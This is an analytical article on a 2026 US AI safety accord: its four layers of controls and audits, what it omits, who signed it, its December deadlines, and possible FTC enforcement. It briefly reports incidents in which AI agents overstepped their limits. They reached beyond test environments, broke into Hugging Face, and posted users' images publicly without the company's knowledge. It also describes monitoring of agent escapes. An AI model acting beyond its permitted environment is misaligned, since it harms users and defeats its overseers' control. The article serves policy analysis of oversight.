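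The accord was short and didn't create a federal regulator, so both supporters and opponents of one could accept it. It is 308 words long, according to AI Central's critical commentary *Incumbent Advantage*. It begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is much the same as Zuckerberg's argument against a common safety body.

### The four layers

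The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, which describes four layers of "controls and audits".

In the first layer, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. This last requirement followed such incidents that summer. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed a test in which a model reached beyond its intended environment.

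The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator that separately assesses the controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the first three layers and makes sure the company acts on them.

Suppose a company has software that should alert staff when an agent under test contacts an outside computer. The internal team could stage a harmless escape to see whether the alert arrives, and the auditor could repeat the exercise without warning. If the alert failed, the auditor would tell the board committee directly, so managers couldn't keep the failure from it. Banks and manufacturers have long used similar arrangements, according to National Law Review.

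But the auditor's task is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If its software monitors only for attacks on outside computers, an auditor could approve it without checking whether anyone monitors for help with biological weapons. The accord also does not require the board committee to do anything specific about a serious finding, such as stopping a release. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who defy him.

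### What the text leaves out

The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no common standard for the audit. Nobody outside the company has to approve its choice of auditor, and nobody has to publish the findings. No agency supervises compliance, and there is no penalty for a breach. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor, agree on a narrow list of controls to examine, keep the report private and announce that it had passed. The Illinois audit law, by contrast, has rules on independence and publication.

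The accord also gives nobody the authority to admit another company or to remove one that stops complying. The principles cover every company that trains and deploys frontier models, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that far more companies deploy models than train them. Any of these companies could still adopt the four layers and say so.

The wording is also weak. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* carries a critique by a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investments for security risks. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official objects that the accord's signatories only "believe" each company "should" have the four layers, a statement nobody can prove false, and that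 they use "will" only for their plan to meet regularly. This is mostly fair, but the former official overlooks the promise in the last line of the text, where the signatories state that their companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. The September text gave no date for keeping that promise.

### Who signed and who did not

Five of the six signatories are leading American developers of frontier models. The sixth, Nvidia, also trains models, but its main business is selling the chips that other developers use.

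The most important American absentees are Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop their own models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting, as did the leaders of the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It is unclear whether they declined to sign or nobody asked them. Microsoft and Amazon also run cloud services through which businesses use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so without them the accord has a gap in its coverage of deployment as well as training.

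No foreign developer signed the accord, so Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have no obligations under it, although Americans can download some of their models. The accord also doesn't bind future competitors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly supports the accord, asks what would happen if a new frontier developer decided not to follow it. Courts might come to treat the four layers as the industry's standard of care, but that would take lawsuits and time.

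Small developers also had no part in writing rules that may later apply to them. That summer, they had already complained about a separate federal framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House had discussed that framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies in early August.

### The December deadlines

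On 3 December, members of a federal task force on AI met representatives of the six companies to set dates. The White House listed SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI. CNA (2026) carries a Reuters summary of the White House statement. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes more of the part on technical controls in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

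| Deadline | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for internal technical controls | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

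The last promise is the weakest, though it covers the layer that is supposed to oversee the others. A company that really tried to arrange a committee meeting in January will have kept the promise even if its committee first meets in March.

The second promise is also limited, since it sets a date for announcing a plan but not for having the controls in place. An auditor hired on 31 December could start work a month before the minimum standards exist. The word "internal" also suggests that each company will write its own standards, in which case an auditor's approval could mean different things at Google and xAI.

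The roadmap is the easiest of the four steps for outsiders to check, because the companies have to announce it, while they could do the other three in private. Naming an auditor would help, but the White House's account of the meeting doesn't name one or list any new signatories.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. It adds some, because before December a company without an auditor could say it was still looking and had no deadline to miss. But the Seoul commitments also had a deadline, and several companies missed it with few consequences.

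### When a broken promise becomes deception

The accord sets no penalty, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Cato argues that by publishing their promises, the companies have given the FTC a way to punish them for falling short. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, a commentary for an association of privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan also thinks the FTC can enforce the accord.

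Under a policy it adopted in 1983, the FTC would have to prove that the company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead customers who interpreted it reasonably. It would also have to prove that the claim was material, meaning likely to affect those customers' choices. It wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC would first need a clear enough claim. A belief that companies "should" have auditors is an opinion about good practice, while the closing statement that each company is "committed" is closer to a promise. The December deadlines are more precise, but the White House published the wording, so the FTC would have to show that the company itself made or adopted the promise. The best evidence might be any sales material in which the company told business customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls.

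The claim would also have to be false or misleading. The FTC could easily show this if the company had never hired an auditor. If the company had hired a lenient one, the FTC would have to argue about the meaning of "independent" and "robust", which the accord doesn't define.

Zuckerberg may have made it easier to show that the promise was material. The day after the signing, he wrote that it "should give people more confidence" that each developer's technology would work as intended. That statement would make it awkward for Meta to argue later that customers ignored the promise.

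The FTC has experience with comparable claims. *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* (Messieh, 2024) counts 47 cases the agency had brought over unfair or deceptive cybersecurity practices. Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does* describes another case, involving an online service that created cheques on whatever bank account a customer named. The service later claimed to have adopted verification that customers controlled the accounts, but the FTC alleged that it did not consistently require it. A developer that claimed to monitor every training run but skipped some would be making a similar mistake.

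Some FTC settlements with digital businesses have cost $100 million or more, according to Mondaq, whose examples involve fees, subscriptions and blocked accounts, among other things. For a first deception that cost customers nothing, the FTC would more likely obtain an order setting rules for the company's conduct, and a fine would follow only if the company broke the order. Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a privacy order issued seven years earlier.

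The order might do more good than the fine, because the FTC can use it to require regular reports and outside monitoring. A first case could replace one company's vague promise with a specific duty the FTC could enforce.

### Why the threat may be weak

Deception law applies only to companies that make promises. Microsoft never signed the accord, so it can't be accused of breaking it. The threat of an FTC case therefore gives other companies a reason to stay out and signatories a reason to keep their promises vague. A signatory could also announce that it was dropping the accord, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. It would then be hard to argue that the old promise had misled customers who signed up after the announcement.

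Cato has doubts about its own argument. It says it is unclear which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls are robust, or whether a good audit would protect a company from a lawsuit. It is also unsure the government would stop at lawsuits, since the government had already used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Cato worries that officials could use the accord's vagueness to punish companies they dislike, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning.

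Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, has nearly the opposite worry. In the WBOI interview *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she called the accord "laughably toothless" and doubted that the FTC would seriously investigate chief executives who have private lunches with the president. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure".

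Both worries could be justified, because an agency with wide discretion can spare its friends and punish its critics. Clear audit standards would reduce both risks, since a company could show it had met them and outsiders could notice when the FTC ignored a breach.

Khan would rather the government use laws that don't depend on a promise, such as those against hacking and selling defective products. These laws would apply equally to the six signatories, Microsoft and any new developer. But they may be hard to apply to AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan cites testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm that the main federal hacking law applies only if a person gains access intentionally. If an agent breaks in without instructions, it may be impossible to find a person who intended it.

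### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September, the day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies. The inquiry had started weeks earlier, so it was not an attempt to enforce the accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the inquiry concerns potentially unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents.

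According to Zweifel-Keegan, the inquiry covers controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. AI Central reports that OpenAI's agents posted users' images on public websites without the company's knowledge. If so, that incident is closer to the FTC's usual work than the Hugging Face break-in, because it directly affected consumers.

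Zweifel-Keegan lists METR alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a subject of the investigation. AI Central reports only that the FTC plans to compel testimony from METR, which had examined several of the incidents. Whether it is a subject or a witness matters to METR, but either role could make other evaluators more cautious. A small non-profit may hesitate to investigate the next incident if it expects to need lawyers afterwards. But the FTC can also demand records that a company chose not to show METR, and so find out whether METR received complete information.

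Whether the FTC would bring a case over the accord depends heavily on its chairman, Andrew Ferguson. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed penalising Rytr for an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He argued that the law required proof of substantial injury, and that the FTC shouldn't punish a developer because others could misuse its product. After he became chairman, the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr. He might therefore be slow to act over a possible harm. But a case about the accord would concern the company's own statement, so his objection about misuse by others would not apply. In September 2026 he also rejected the idea that companies could blame their AI agents, which he compared to tools.

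Ferguson is also a vice chair of the federal task force, whose members set the December deadlines with the companies. If a company missed one, he would have to decide whether to investigate it for breaking a promise that his task force colleagues had negotiated.

### A draft for a later law

The signatories concede that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. National Law Review says this may be the most interesting sentence in the accord. Congress could require effective controls and independent testing, and regulators could add the missing rules on auditors, methods and reporting. Such a law might age better than one that prescribed how to build a model. The FRONTIER Act already contains many of these ideas.

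Cato likes the accord partly because it lets companies choose auditors without a government licence, which avoids licensing delays. It adds that after an accident, audit records could help courts tell negligence from a risk nobody had foreseen. That would work only if the auditors kept detailed records and the courts could get them.

AI Central regards the same sentence as a trap for smaller companies. It argues that the six signatories already have all four layers, so a law based on the accord would cost them almost nothing, while open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors would have to build everything from scratch. The concern about smaller companies' costs is reasonable, but the claim that the signatories already have all four layers is probably exaggerated, since they would then hardly need until the end of December to hire an auditor. A serious law would probably cost some signatories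 a lot, particularly xAI, whose safety framework has been graded poorly.

The signatories' regular meetings carry an antitrust risk. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. Lawyers may therefore limit the meetings to narrow technical subjects, which would slow any attempt to agree on a common audit standard.

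The task force must write its own report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Trump announced the task force on 4 October and gave it 120 days, so the report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's last deadline.
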